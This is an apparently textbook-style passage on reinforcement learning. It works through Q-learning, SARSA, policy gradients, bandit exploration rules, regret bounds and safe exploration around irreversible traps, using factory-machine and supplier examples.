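Suppose the operator starts with a Good machine, all values at 0, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The machine wears out on its first run and the operator tries a repair. Later it wears out again, and this time the operator keeps running it.

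| Experience | New estimate | Change in the stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Run when Good, earn 10, now Worn | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | Run when Good: 0 to 5 |
| Repair when Worn, pay 10, now Good | −10 + 0.9 × 5 = −5.5 | Repair when Worn: 0 to −2.75 |
| Run when Worn, earn 4, still Worn | 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 4 | Run when Worn: 0 to 2 |
| Run when Worn, earn 4, still Worn | 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8 | Run when Worn: 2 to 3.9 |

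An operator who always takes the action with the highest estimated value will never make another repair. When the machine wears out for the second time, the estimated value is 0 for running it and −2.75 for repairing it. After n runs on a Worn machine, the estimate for running it is 40 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), which tends to 40. Q-learning changes only the estimate for the action taken, so the estimate for repairing it stays at −2.75, although the true value of a repair is 52.5.

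Every update followed the rule correctly, but the operator judged the repair when a Good machine seemed to be worth only 5, and never tried it again after learning more. The operator's later experience doesn't reveal the mistake. The value of 40 is correct for someone who never repairs, so the temporal-difference errors shrink to zero. As Rawat warns, a reinforcement learning algorithm can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong.

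### Learning a model

TD learning and Q-learning are model-free, meaning they do not estimate the transition probabilities. A model-based learner estimates them from how often each action led to each result, then solves the resulting MDP.

This can make better use of the same experience. Suppose the repaired machine wears out again on its ninth run. The operator has now seen two wear-outs in ten runs, which gives the correct probability of 0.2. The operator also knows that a repair costs 10 and produces a Good machine. After running the Worn machine once and seeing that it earns 4 and stays Worn, the operator can calculate the true value of a repair, which is 52.5.

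The operator was lucky, though. Repairs are worthwhile only if a Good machine's chance of wearing out on each run is below about 0.32. If the repaired machine lasts five runs or fewer, which happens about two-thirds of the time, the observed frequency of wearing out is at least one in three. The operator then stops repairing the machine, never sees it in Good condition again and never corrects the estimate. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) warn against acting as if the current model were accurate early in learning.

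Learning a model also takes more memory than Q-learning. With n states and k actions, a table of transition probabilities can need n²k entries, while Q-learning needs nk. The learner must then compute a policy from the model, and errors in the model can build up over a long plan.

Many methods lie between the two approaches. In Sutton's Dyna, the learner makes an ordinary Q-learning update after each real step, then several more using transitions generated by its model. Another method stores and reuses old transitions, so the operator can learn from the one repair again after the value of a Good machine has risen. Watkins and Dayan point out that reusing old transitions endlessly gives the same result as solving a model built from the observed frequencies.

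### When Q-learning converges

Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning's values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1 under the following conditions:

- The world is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the learner can see the state. The transition probabilities never change, so the theorem does not cover an operator who sees only a gauge, or a machine whose wear depends on an age that the state leaves out.
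- The learner keeps a separate value for each state and action, as in a table.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits. This rules out the investor who stakes everything on each coin toss, because the gains and losses grow with the investor's wealth.
- The discount factor is below 1. The proof also extends to a γ of 1 if the process is certain to reach a final state eventually.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
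- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.

Learning rates of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on meet the fifth condition. They add up to enough to overcome any initial error, but shrink fast enough for chance variations to average out. A constant rate of 0.5 doesn't meet the condition, because the stored value would keep jumping. Even if all the operator's values were correct, a run on a Good machine would give a new estimate of 72.5 if the machine stayed Good and 57.3 if it wore out. However, shrinking rates suit only a world that stays the same, because they also make the learner slower to notice a change.

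The operator who never repaired again violated the last condition. Watkins and Dayan argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. The condition assumes that the learner can always recover and try again, so an operator with a single machine cannot meet it if one action can wreck the machine for good. But the trials do not have to form a continuous run, so an engineer with a simulator can reset a wrecked machine and continue.

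The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each transition the learner has experienced goes on a card, with the newest on top, and the bottom card holds the initial values. To take an action in a state, the player goes down through the deck to the first card that matches that state and action, then tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to the next state it shows, keeping only the cards below it. On tails, the player continues down to the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial value and stops.

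The operator's first two transitions make a short deck. A player who chooses to repair a Worn machine has a half chance of getting heads, which means paying 10 and moving to Good with one transition card left. Running the machine from there is worth ½ × 10 = 5, so the repair is worth ½ × (−10 + 0.9 × 5) = −2.75, the same as the Q-learning value. Watkins and Dayan proved that the stored values are always the optimal values of this game, and that the game becomes more like the real world as the deck grows.

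Published proofs in this field sometimes contain serious errors, so Zhang's *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) uses the proof-checking language Lean to check that Q-learning converges. In Zhang's version, the learner chooses actions by a fixed policy, and the learning rate depends on the total number of steps. The policy must be able to reach any combination of state and action from any other. An operator who never repairs the machine fails this condition, and no policy can meet it if the machine can break permanently.

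Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the value estimates are accurate during learning. Q-learning takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates, which tends to select one that is too high. If ten actions are all worth 0 but the estimates contain random errors, the highest estimate will probably be above 0. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to select the best action and the other to evaluate it.

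### Replacing the table with a neural network

A table for backgammon would need about 10²⁰ rows, and a learner would visit almost none of them. Practical systems instead use function approximation, which calculates values from a formula with adjustable weights, such as a weighted sum of features of the state or a neural network. Updating the estimate for one position changes the estimates for others, so the learner can deal with positions it has never seen. But correcting one position can introduce an error in another, which cannot happen with a table.

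Sutton and Barto describe a "deadly triad" of features that can make learning unstable when combined: function approximation, bootstrapping (updating one estimate from another), and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from actions chosen by a different one). Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the values of the best policy even when the learner follows a different one.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and γ is 0.99. There are no rewards, so both states are worth 0. Suppose the learner estimates their values as w and 2w, where w is a single learned weight. Both estimates are correct when w is 0. An update in state 1 moves w toward 0.99 × 2w, almost double its current value. An update in state 2 moves the estimate 2w only slightly, toward 1.98w. With a learning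 rate of 0.1, a learner that updates the two states equally often multiplies w by about 1.09 per pair of updates. After 100 pairs, w is more than 7,000 times its starting value. A learner that followed the process would leave state 1 after one step, and its updates in state 2 would slowly bring w to 0.

The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games about as well as a professional human tester, has all three features of the triad, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Its designers made it more stable by training it on random samples of stored transitions and by taking its estimates for the next state from a target network, a copy of the main network that is updated only occasionally.

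Researchers have proved that some learners of this kind converge, but only under strong assumptions. One result described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the network to be able to represent the true action values exactly, which is hard to check when nobody knows those values. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable version of Q-learning that estimates action values as a weighted sum of features. This version uses a target network and limits extreme values, but its accuracy still depends on how well the features represent the solution.

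A learner can fail to find the optimal policy even when its formula can represent the optimal values exactly. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, ran a variant of DQN three times under this condition, on an MDP with two states and two actions. Each run began with a nearly optimal policy. One run reached the optimal policy, another settled on a worse one, and the third kept switching between two worse ones. The weights determine which actions the learner takes, and therefore which data it learns from. When a small change in the weights alters the preferred action, the data change abruptly and can push the weights back again, a problem that more data would not solve.

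Instability may be less common than researchers once feared. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) proved that the average squared size of the weights stays bounded if the learner keeps exploring according to a suitable smooth rule. This guarantees only that the weights approach a bounded region, which may contain poor policies. They also proved that the learner's values converge to the optimal ones when it stores them in a table.

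### Policy gradients

Another approach is to adjust the policy directly. Let θ be the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and let τ be a trajectory, the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode. If G(τ) is the return, the expected return is

J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) G(τ)

where the sum covers all trajectories. The agent should change θ in the direction that increases J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. It cannot calculate this from the sum because it does not know the probabilities P. But the gradient of a logarithm satisfies ∇log P = ∇P / P, so ∇P can be replaced by P∇log P:

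∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) G(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ) = E[G(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ)]

This is an expected value, so the agent can estimate it from sample episodes. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms disappear from the gradient because they do not depend on θ. After an episode, the agent can therefore make the update

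θ ← θ + α G(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

The REINFORCE method makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the return that followed. Its derivation assumes that the policy's parameters, θ, affect the environment only through the agent's actions, which would be false if an insurer set the premium by predicting how the agent would act.

Suppose an operator with a Worn machine chooses at the start between repairing it whenever it wears out, for an average return of 52.5, and never repairing it, for an average of 40. The operator chooses repairs with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is ½ when θ is 0. If the returns equal their averages, choosing repairs changes θ by +26.3α and choosing never to repair changes it by −20α. The average change is about +3.1α, which correctly makes repairs more likely, but the individual updates are much larger and have opposite signs. Subtracting a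 baseline of 46.25, the average of the two returns, makes both updates about +3.1α. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities always add up to 1. Actor-critic methods use TD learning to estimate a baseline for each state.

REINFORCE stores only the policy's parameters and does not need the Markov property. An operator who sees only a gauge can use REINFORCE to improve a policy based on the latest reading, though the best policy of that kind may still be poor. REINFORCE also needs complete episodes generated by the current policy, and it can stop at a policy that no small change would improve. Learning slows when the policy rarely tries the better option. If the operator chose repairs only 1% of the time, the average update would fall from 3.1α to about 0.12α. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm in the coin-toss experiment,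 is a policy gradient method, and developers use related methods to train language models.

### SARSA and the cliff

SARSA is an on-policy relative of Q-learning, which means that it learns the values of the policy the learner is actually following. Its name comes from the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action in its update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here a′ is the action the learner takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the action with the highest value. For the operator's first repair, the two methods give the same value if the operator then runs the Good machine. But if the operator experiments by repairing the Good machine, an action whose value is still 0, SARSA gives the first repair a value of 0.5 × (−10 + 0.9 × 0) = −5, while Q-learning still gives −2.75.

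Sutton and Barto show an effect of this difference in their cliff-walking task. A learner crosses a grid from a start square to a goal, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. Rewards are not discounted. Both learners usually take the action with the highest value, but choose at random with probability 0.1 to explore.

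Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff, while SARSA learns a longer path farther away. During training, the Q-learning agent receives less reward because its random moves sometimes take it over the edge. With four possible moves, it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each square beside the cliff, or about 22% over a crossing that passes ten such squares.

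Q-learning values each step as if the learner will make no more mistakes, so it treats a square beside the cliff as safe. SARSA gives the same square a lower value because it includes the expected losses from the learner's future random moves. Both methods estimate expected returns, so the difference comes from their assumptions about what the learner will do next, not from caution about risk.

Philosophers disagree about a similar problem. Suppose a reviewer's best option is to accept a book and review it on time, but the reviewer knows that after accepting it they would put off the work indefinitely. Possibilists think the reviewer should accept because they could write the review on time, while actualists think the reviewer should decline because they would never write it. Q-learning evaluates actions as a possibilist would, and SARSA evaluates them as an actualist would.

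The better method for an engineer depends on whether the mistakes will continue. If the learner trains in a simulator and stops exploring before anyone uses it, the path beside the cliff is better because it takes 13 steps, while a path along the top of the grid takes 17. If the learner has to keep exploring on a real cliff, or its motors sometimes slip in the same way, SARSA's path is better. The two methods eventually agree if exploration gradually stops. Singh et al. note that an off-policy method can, at least in principle, separate exploration from the policy it is learning, while an on-policy method cannot. A convergence proof for SARSA therefore has to specify how the learner explores in more detail than one for Q-learning.

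## Deciding how much to explore

In the cliff example, both learners moved at random one time in ten. Their designers chose that figure, and neither Q-learning nor SARSA determines whether it was a good one. A learner that seldom experiments may never find the best action, as happened to the operator who gave up on repairs, while one that experiments often keeps taking actions it has already learned are bad. This is the trade-off between exploration, which is acting to find something out, and exploitation, which is acting on what has already been learned.

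The simplest version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". There is only one state, and at each step the learner picks one of several options, each with a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. Picking an option does not change any option's distribution, so the only reason to pick one that looks worse is to learn about it.

### Why an option that looks worse can be the right choice

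Suppose the factory's owner needs two spare parts and orders them one at a time. The usual supplier sends a good part with a known probability p. A new supplier has an unknown success rate, and the owner considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. A good part is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

With this uniform prior, the probability that the new supplier's next part will be good is (g + 1)/(g + b + 2) after g good parts and b bad ones. It is 1/2 before the first order, 2/3 after one good part and 1/3 after one bad part.

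Let p be between 1/2 and 2/3. An owner who tries the new supplier first should stay after a good part and switch back after a bad one, which gives an expected total of

1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × p = 5/6 + p/2

An owner who starts with the usual supplier learns nothing, has no reason to switch, and gets 2p on average. Trying the new supplier first is therefore better when 5/6 + p/2 is more than 2p, or when p is below 5/9 (about 0.556). If p is 0.54, trying the new supplier loses 0.04 on average on the first order, but knowing the result adds an average of about 0.063 to the second.

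Information is worth more when there is more time to use it. With three orders, the threshold rises to 13/22, or about 0.59. With endless orders and a γ of 0.9, it is about 0.70, so the owner should try a supplier who seems likely to succeed only half the time, even if the usual one succeeds two-thirds of the time.

### Bayes-optimal exploration

The owner in this example is Bayes-optimal, which means they maximise expected return under their own prior, including the value of what they will learn. A Bayes-optimal policy is the best one for someone who knows only that the environment came from the prior. As *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) points out, it may not be the best policy for the true environment.

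The calculation included no bonus for curiosity. Information had value because the owner's beliefs were part of the state, as they were for the operator with the gauge. The Bayes-adaptive MDP extends this to any MDP whose transition probabilities the learner does not know. Its states, called hyper-states, combine the physical state with a record of the transitions seen so far. For example, an operator might be in the hyper-state "Good, after four runs that left the machine Good and one that wore it out". With a uniform prior, the next run wears the machine out with probability 2/7, and the record then shows two such runs. The operator can calculate these probabilities without knowing the machine's true ones, so the Bellman optimality equation applies again:

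V*(s, φ) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a, φ) (r + γV*(s′, φ′))

Here φ is the record before the step and φ′ is the record after it. An informative action is valuable because the information it adds to φ′ can help the agent choose better later.

The number of hyper-states grows exponentially with the number of steps. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the number reachable after t steps as |S|ᵗ, where |S| is the number of physical states, so ten states could lead to ten billion hyper-states in ten steps. Practical methods therefore sample possible futures rather than consider them all. The method in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) provably converges to the Bayes-optimal policy, but only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

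### Gittins's index

Bandits are a surprising exception. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) retells a story in which a well-known mathematician is asked what he would say if he heard that the bandit problem had been solved, and replies that it is not the kind of problem that can be solved. John Gittins solved it in the 1970s by showing that the learner can score each option without looking at the others and always pick the one with the highest score.

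The score is the sure payment per step that would make the learner indifferent between taking that payment and trying the option. For the new supplier with a γ of 0.9 it is the threshold of 0.70. The formula is

G = max over stopping rules of (expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted number of steps before stopping)

For example, in the two-order problem, suppose the owner orders once, and again only if the first part is good. On average, the owner can expect 5/6 good parts from 3/2 orders, or 5/9 good parts per order.

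Looking one step ahead is not enough to find the best option. In an example from Scully and Terenin, you can take only one prize. You already have an open box containing 10, and can pay 1 each to open two others. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If you could open only one more box, Box 1 would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But you can open the other box if the first one you open is empty, which makes starting with Box 2 worth 11.4 and starting with Box 1 only 11.3. The indices, 13 for Box 2 and 12 for Box 1, give the right order.

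The theorem requires the options to be independent and to stay unchanged while the learner isn't using them. If both suppliers buy steel from the same mill, a bad part from one is evidence about the other, and the theorem no longer applies. It doesn't apply to the factory machine either, because running and repairing act on the same state. Even a bandit with success-or-failure rewards has infinitely many possible records, so people usually approximate the index. Scully and Terenin argue that the index performs very well in many problems where it is not optimal.

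### Three practical rules

Most learners use a simpler rule. The learner in the cliff example used ε-greedy, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. *Exploration Potential* (2016) notes that the leading deep reinforcement learning systems of its day relied on this rule, and calls it a poor one. When an ε-greedy learner picks at random, it is as likely to choose an option that has failed a thousand times as one it has hardly tested.

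Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules take account of how much the learner knows. The learner tries each option once, then always picks the one with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of steps so far and n is the number of times it has picked that option. Suppose that after 100 orders an owner who knows neither supplier's rate has ordered 80 times from one, with 60% good parts, and 20 times from the other, with 45%. The scores are 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94 and 0.45 + 0.68 = 1.13, so the next order goes to the second supplier. Its score will fall as the orders accumulate, unless it turns out to be better than it looked.

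Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, has three steps:

1. Draw one possible environment at random from the learner's current beliefs.
2. Take the action that would be best in that environment.
3. Update the beliefs using the result.

The learner picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, according to its beliefs. If the usual supplier's rate of good parts is known to be 0.6 and the new supplier's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a random draw for the new supplier exceeds 0.6 with probability 0.4, so the owner tries the new supplier with that probability. The probability then falls to 0.16 if the first part is bad, or rises to 0.64 if it is good.

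### Regret and the Lai–Robbins bound

To compare these rules, researchers measure regret, the shortfall between what the learner earned and what a stated comparison policy would have earned. For a bandit the comparison is usually with always picking the best option. If Δₐ is the difference in average reward between the best option and option a, and Nₐ(T) is the number of times the learner picks a in T steps, then

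Regret(T) = Σₐ Δₐ E[Nₐ(T)]

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that, for any reasonable strategy, regret must eventually grow at least as fast as

Σₐ (Δₐ / KL(a, a*)) × ln T

where the sum covers the options that are not best. "Reasonable" excludes strategies such as always picking the first option, which has no regret when that option is best and a great deal when it isn't. KL(a, a*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results from option a show that they did not come from the best option a*.

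The logarithm arises because the best option can perform poorly by bad luck. After n tries of an option, the chance that it is the best but has produced such poor results is roughly e^(−n KL). If the learner then abandons it for the remaining steps, the expected loss is about T times that chance. Keeping this loss small requires n to be about ln T / KL.

For two suppliers with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.020 and the bound is about 4.9 ln T, or 34 lost parts in a thousand orders and 68 in a million. An ε-greedy owner with an ε of 0.1 picks the worse supplier at least 5% of the time and loses at least 5,000 parts in a million orders. However, the bound describes the long run, and *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) reports that strategies in simulations consistently have less regret than its main term.

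| Rule | Growth of regret over T steps |
|---|---|
| ε-greedy with a constant ε | Proportional to T |
| UCB | Proportional to ln T |
| KL-UCB | Matches the Lai–Robbins bound for success-or-failure rewards |
| Thompson sampling | Matches the Lai–Robbins bound for success-or-failure rewards |

An ε-greedy learner can also achieve logarithmic regret if ε shrinks like 1/t, but the right rate depends on the gap between the options, which the learner doesn't know. KL-UCB replaces UCB's margin with a tighter one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) proved that it has a better guarantee than UCB for any bounded rewards. Thompson sampling was proposed in 1933, but whether it was optimal remained an open question until *Thompson Sampling: An Asymptotically Optimal Finite-Time Analysis* (Kaufmann, Korda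 and Munos, 2012) proved that it is asymptotically optimal when each reward is 0 or 1.

These guarantees hold for a fixed pair of suppliers as the number of orders grows. If an adversary who knows the number of orders, T, can choose the success rates, the best achievable regret with K suppliers is of order √(KT). The adversary makes the gap between the success rates about 1/√T, which is too small to detect in T orders, so the learner loses about that much on each of a large share of them.

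### Two standards that can conflict

A learner has vanishing regret if its average regret per step tends to zero in every environment it might face. A Bayes-optimal learner may not have vanishing regret. Suppose the usual supplier's rate is 0.6 and γ is 0.9. The new supplier's index is 0.70, so the owner tries it. If the first part is bad, the index falls to about 0.50 and the owner goes back to the usual supplier permanently. But a new supplier with a true rate of 0.9 has a one in ten chance of sending a bad first part. If that happens, the owner loses 0.3 on every later order, while believing that the new supplier's rate is about 1/3.

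The owner made no mistake, given the uniform prior. Under that prior, suppliers whose first part is bad produce good parts at an average rate of 1/3, and few are good enough to justify a second order. But this reasoning is only as good as the prior. An owner with a more optimistic prior would have ordered again and might have discovered the supplier's true rate.

Vanishing regret doesn't depend on a prior, but it allows a lot of waste. A learner could pick at random for a million steps before switching to UCB, and its average regret would still tend to zero. With a γ of 0.9, the first ten orders carry 65% of the total weight, so a guarantee about the distant future covers almost nothing that matters to this owner. In a medical trial, each early step is a patient who may get a worse treatment.

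In some problems a learner can do fairly well by both standards. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof by Guha and Munagala that in two-option bandits, for any number of steps, Thompson sampling picks the worse option at most twice as often as the best possible policy does, on average over the prior.

### The case for optimism

The usual argument for the Bayesian standard is that rational preferences require it. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for agents that already have rewards. They consider bets that assign a reward, positive or negative, to each possible outcome, and propose four axioms:

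1. The agent accepts or rejects every bet, or is willing to do either.
2. It accepts a bet exactly when it rejects the reverse bet, in which every gain becomes an equal loss.
3. If it accepts two bets, it accepts any sum of positive multiples of them.
4. It accepts any bet that is sure to win, and does not reject it.

They proved that such an agent behaves as if it had one probability for each outcome, accepting bets with a positive expected reward and rejecting those with a negative one. Choosing a policy is like choosing a bet on the whole future, so the agent must be Bayesian, as AIXI is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from given probabilities, and this theorem does the reverse. The third axiom would be unreasonable for bets in money, since someone who accepts a small gamble may sensibly refuse the same gamble a thousand times larger.

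*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) weakens the second axiom. An agent that rejects a bet must still accept its reverse, but it may now accept both. Such an agent behaves as if it had a set of probability distributions, and it accepts a bet if the expected reward is positive under any of them. It chooses the policy with the highest value under its most favourable hypothesis.

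One objection is that this agent will lose money. If its probabilities for heads range from 0.3 to 0.7, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 60 cents for one worth $1 on tails, and buying both guarantees a loss of 20 cents. Sunehag and Hutter reply that the agent faces one bet at a time. Their revised third axiom combines rejected bets, not accepted ones, so an agent offered both tickets together would refuse. They add that an agent often has to accept a bet to learn how it would have turned out, and what it learns early can increase its later earnings.

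They illustrate the benefit with a line of six states. The agent starts in the first, where the reward is 0. Each step spent in the next four gives −1, and each step in the last gives either +1 or −1. With a γ of 0.9, walking to the end and staying is worth about 3.1 if the last state is good. If it is bad, walking there and back is worth about −6.1. A Bayesian who thinks the two equally likely expects about −1.5 from going and 0 from staying, so never goes. An optimist assumes the last state is good and goes, then drops that assumption and returns if it is bad.

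The Bayesian's decision is reasonable here, since the possible loss is twice the possible gain. An optimist would go even if the last state were almost certainly bad. Sunehag and Hutter accept that their stricter axioms suit an agent that can plan its whole life in advance, because such an agent already counts the value of information. Their case for optimism is strongest for agents that can plan only a short way ahead. For example, an agent that plans one game at a time will never sacrifice a game to learn something useful for the next thousand.

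Optimism also avoids pointless experiments. Suppose one option is certain to return between 0.7 and 0.8 and another between 0 and 0.3. A learner that always investigates what it is most unsure about would try the second, although it cannot be better. An optimistic learner would ignore the second option but try a third that could return anything from 0.2 to 0.85.

If the true environment is deterministic and is one of a finite number of hypotheses, the optimist eventually acts optimally. Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps at which its policy is worth noticeably less than the best available. With a γ of 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, each hypothesis it has to discard adds at most about 46 such steps. But the comparison is with the best policy from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has destroyed itself makes no further errors by this measure,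 because no policy could do better from there.

### Traps

A trap is an action whose harm the learner cannot undo. Bandit problems have no traps, because every option remains available. Sunehag and Hutter give an example, taken from Hutter's earlier work, of what changes when traps are possible.

In one environment, an agent that starts with action A gets a reward of 1 at every step, and an agent that starts with B always gets 0. In the other environment, A and B are reversed. The agent has no evidence before its first move, so it must choose A with the same probability q in both. After T steps, its expected regret is (1 − q)T in the first environment and qT in the second. These add up to T, so expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one environment, and no learner's average regret per step approaches zero in both.

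If the agent could use one step to find out safely which environment it is in, its regret would be 1 in either. Traps rule out vanishing regret only when the agent cannot identify them without risking them. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) therefore assumes recoverability, roughly that the agent can make up for any mistake, to prove that regret grows more slowly than T.

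When traps are possible, a Bayes-optimal agent still chooses the action with the highest expected return, which can mean taking a serious risk. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.6 at every step, while a risky one gives 1 at every step for ever with probability 0.7 and 0 for ever otherwise. With a γ of 0.9, the expected return is 6 for the safe action and 7 for the risky one, so the agent takes the risky action despite a 30% chance of never receiving any reward.

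### Agents that must try everything

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker goal than vanishing regret. An agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current situation with probability 1. An agent in a trap can meet this standard because its policy is compared only with what is still achievable from there.

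Even so, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that such an agent eventually either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. The paper counts the second outcome as incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world always has some way of destroying itself. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever.

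The proof relies on an unlikely possibility that the agent cannot rule out. Suppose the agent has jumped off a roof twice and decides never to do so again. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen but gives the maximum reward for ever after a third jump. In that environment the agent would always fall short of the best value, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every computable course of action in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt at something dangerous has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% for 1,000 attempts and 0.005% for 10,000.

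One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although he realised he might be missing a lot.

The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed, and it depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment. An engineer who excludes worlds in which a third jump leads to paradise can build a learner that doesn't have to jump. Excluding those worlds means judging them implausible, which is the kind of judgement a prior expresses.

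Cohen and colleagues therefore see some merit in AIXI's tendency to stop exploring. In their example, one action always pays 1/2. Another pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the prior probability that it never starts paying is 1/2. With a γ of 0.9, an agent should try the second action at the start. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103, and another trial is no longer worth giving up the certain 1/2. The agent may miss a large reward by stopping, but the same reasoning would keep an agent from fatally experimenting with cliffs.

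### Ways to explore more safely

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores by sometimes handing control to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching. They proved that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero, provided that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both among its hypotheses.

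The test of Mentee used a 10 × 10 grid with rewards in some squares and permanent traps in others. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

Mentee explores safely, but it can still fall into a trap when it acts on its own mistaken predictions. An earlier design by Vanessa Kosoy avoids this by taking an action in a given state only if the mentor has taken it there before. Its total regret stays finite if the mentor has some chance of choosing the best action in every state, but the design works only when there are finitely many states and the agent can see them. The mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. This interferes less with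 the agent, but a mentor may have avoided a danger only because it never occurred to them, in which case they won't recognise it when the agent approaches.

Resets remove the trap, as when an engineer restarts a wrecked machine in a simulator. This works only as well as the simulator represents the real dangers. Cohen and colleagues compare childhood to a real-world version of this, in which parents let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. The child should learn enough to judge later dangers without trying them.

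The remaining approach is caution. A learner might take only actions that it can probably reverse, or maximise its return in the worst plausible environment. Applied everywhere, the second rule would stop the owner from trying any new supplier, because its success rate might be zero. Sunehag and Hutter suggest a compromise in which the agent first rules out every action that leads to disaster under any of its hypotheses, then chooses optimistically among the rest. The agent can then explore freely where mistakes do little harm, although it may have ruled out the best action. In the example with A and B, it would rule out both and have to reconsider them. The compromise protects the agent only from disasters that its hypotheses include.

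## Acting in a world the learner cannot fully model

Most guarantees for Bayesian learners assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. A prior that gives the true environment any probability above zero has a "grain of truth". Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, explains that a learner with such a prior eventually predicts accurately what will happen under the policy it follows, but this is not guaranteed for a learner whose prior lacks a grain of truth.

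Suppose the factory's owner thinks a new supplier sends good parts either 40% or 90% of the time, with equal probability, but the true rate is 60%. After 60 good parts and 40 bad ones, the odds in favour of 40% are

(0.4/0.9)⁶⁰ × (0.6/0.1)⁴⁰

or about ten billion to one. If the usual supplier's rate is 50%, the owner goes back to it and loses one good part in every ten orders. More evidence would only strengthen the mistake. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses with one another, so the odds never reveal that both are wrong.

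A wider range of hypotheses may not be enough. In Gelb's example, a learner assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and initially considers every bias equally likely, so its probability for heads stays close to the share of heads so far. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the probability settles at 1/2, which is wrong but usable. If the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the learner ends each run giving a probability of nearly 2/3 to the side that just came up, and the next run is entirely the other side.

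The owner could fix the first problem by adding 60% to the list. Gelb argues that no such fix works for the real world, because the world contains the learner and is therefore more complex than any model the learner could hold. One reader replied that a learner can sometimes identify the right hypothesis without being able to compute its predictions in general. For example, it might need to determine whether a function returns the size of a network's largest fully connected group or of its largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute for most networks, but a single query about a fully connected network shows which one the function returns. The response was that such cases are contrived. Nobody is likely to find a set of hypotheses that people can write down, that a machine can learn from, and that includes an exact description of the universe.

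### AIXI and its prior

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, avoids leaving out the truth by considering every environment that a program could describe. It follows the policy

π* = argmax over π of Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν)

where the sum covers all these environments ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected discounted return of policy π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. As evidence comes in, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

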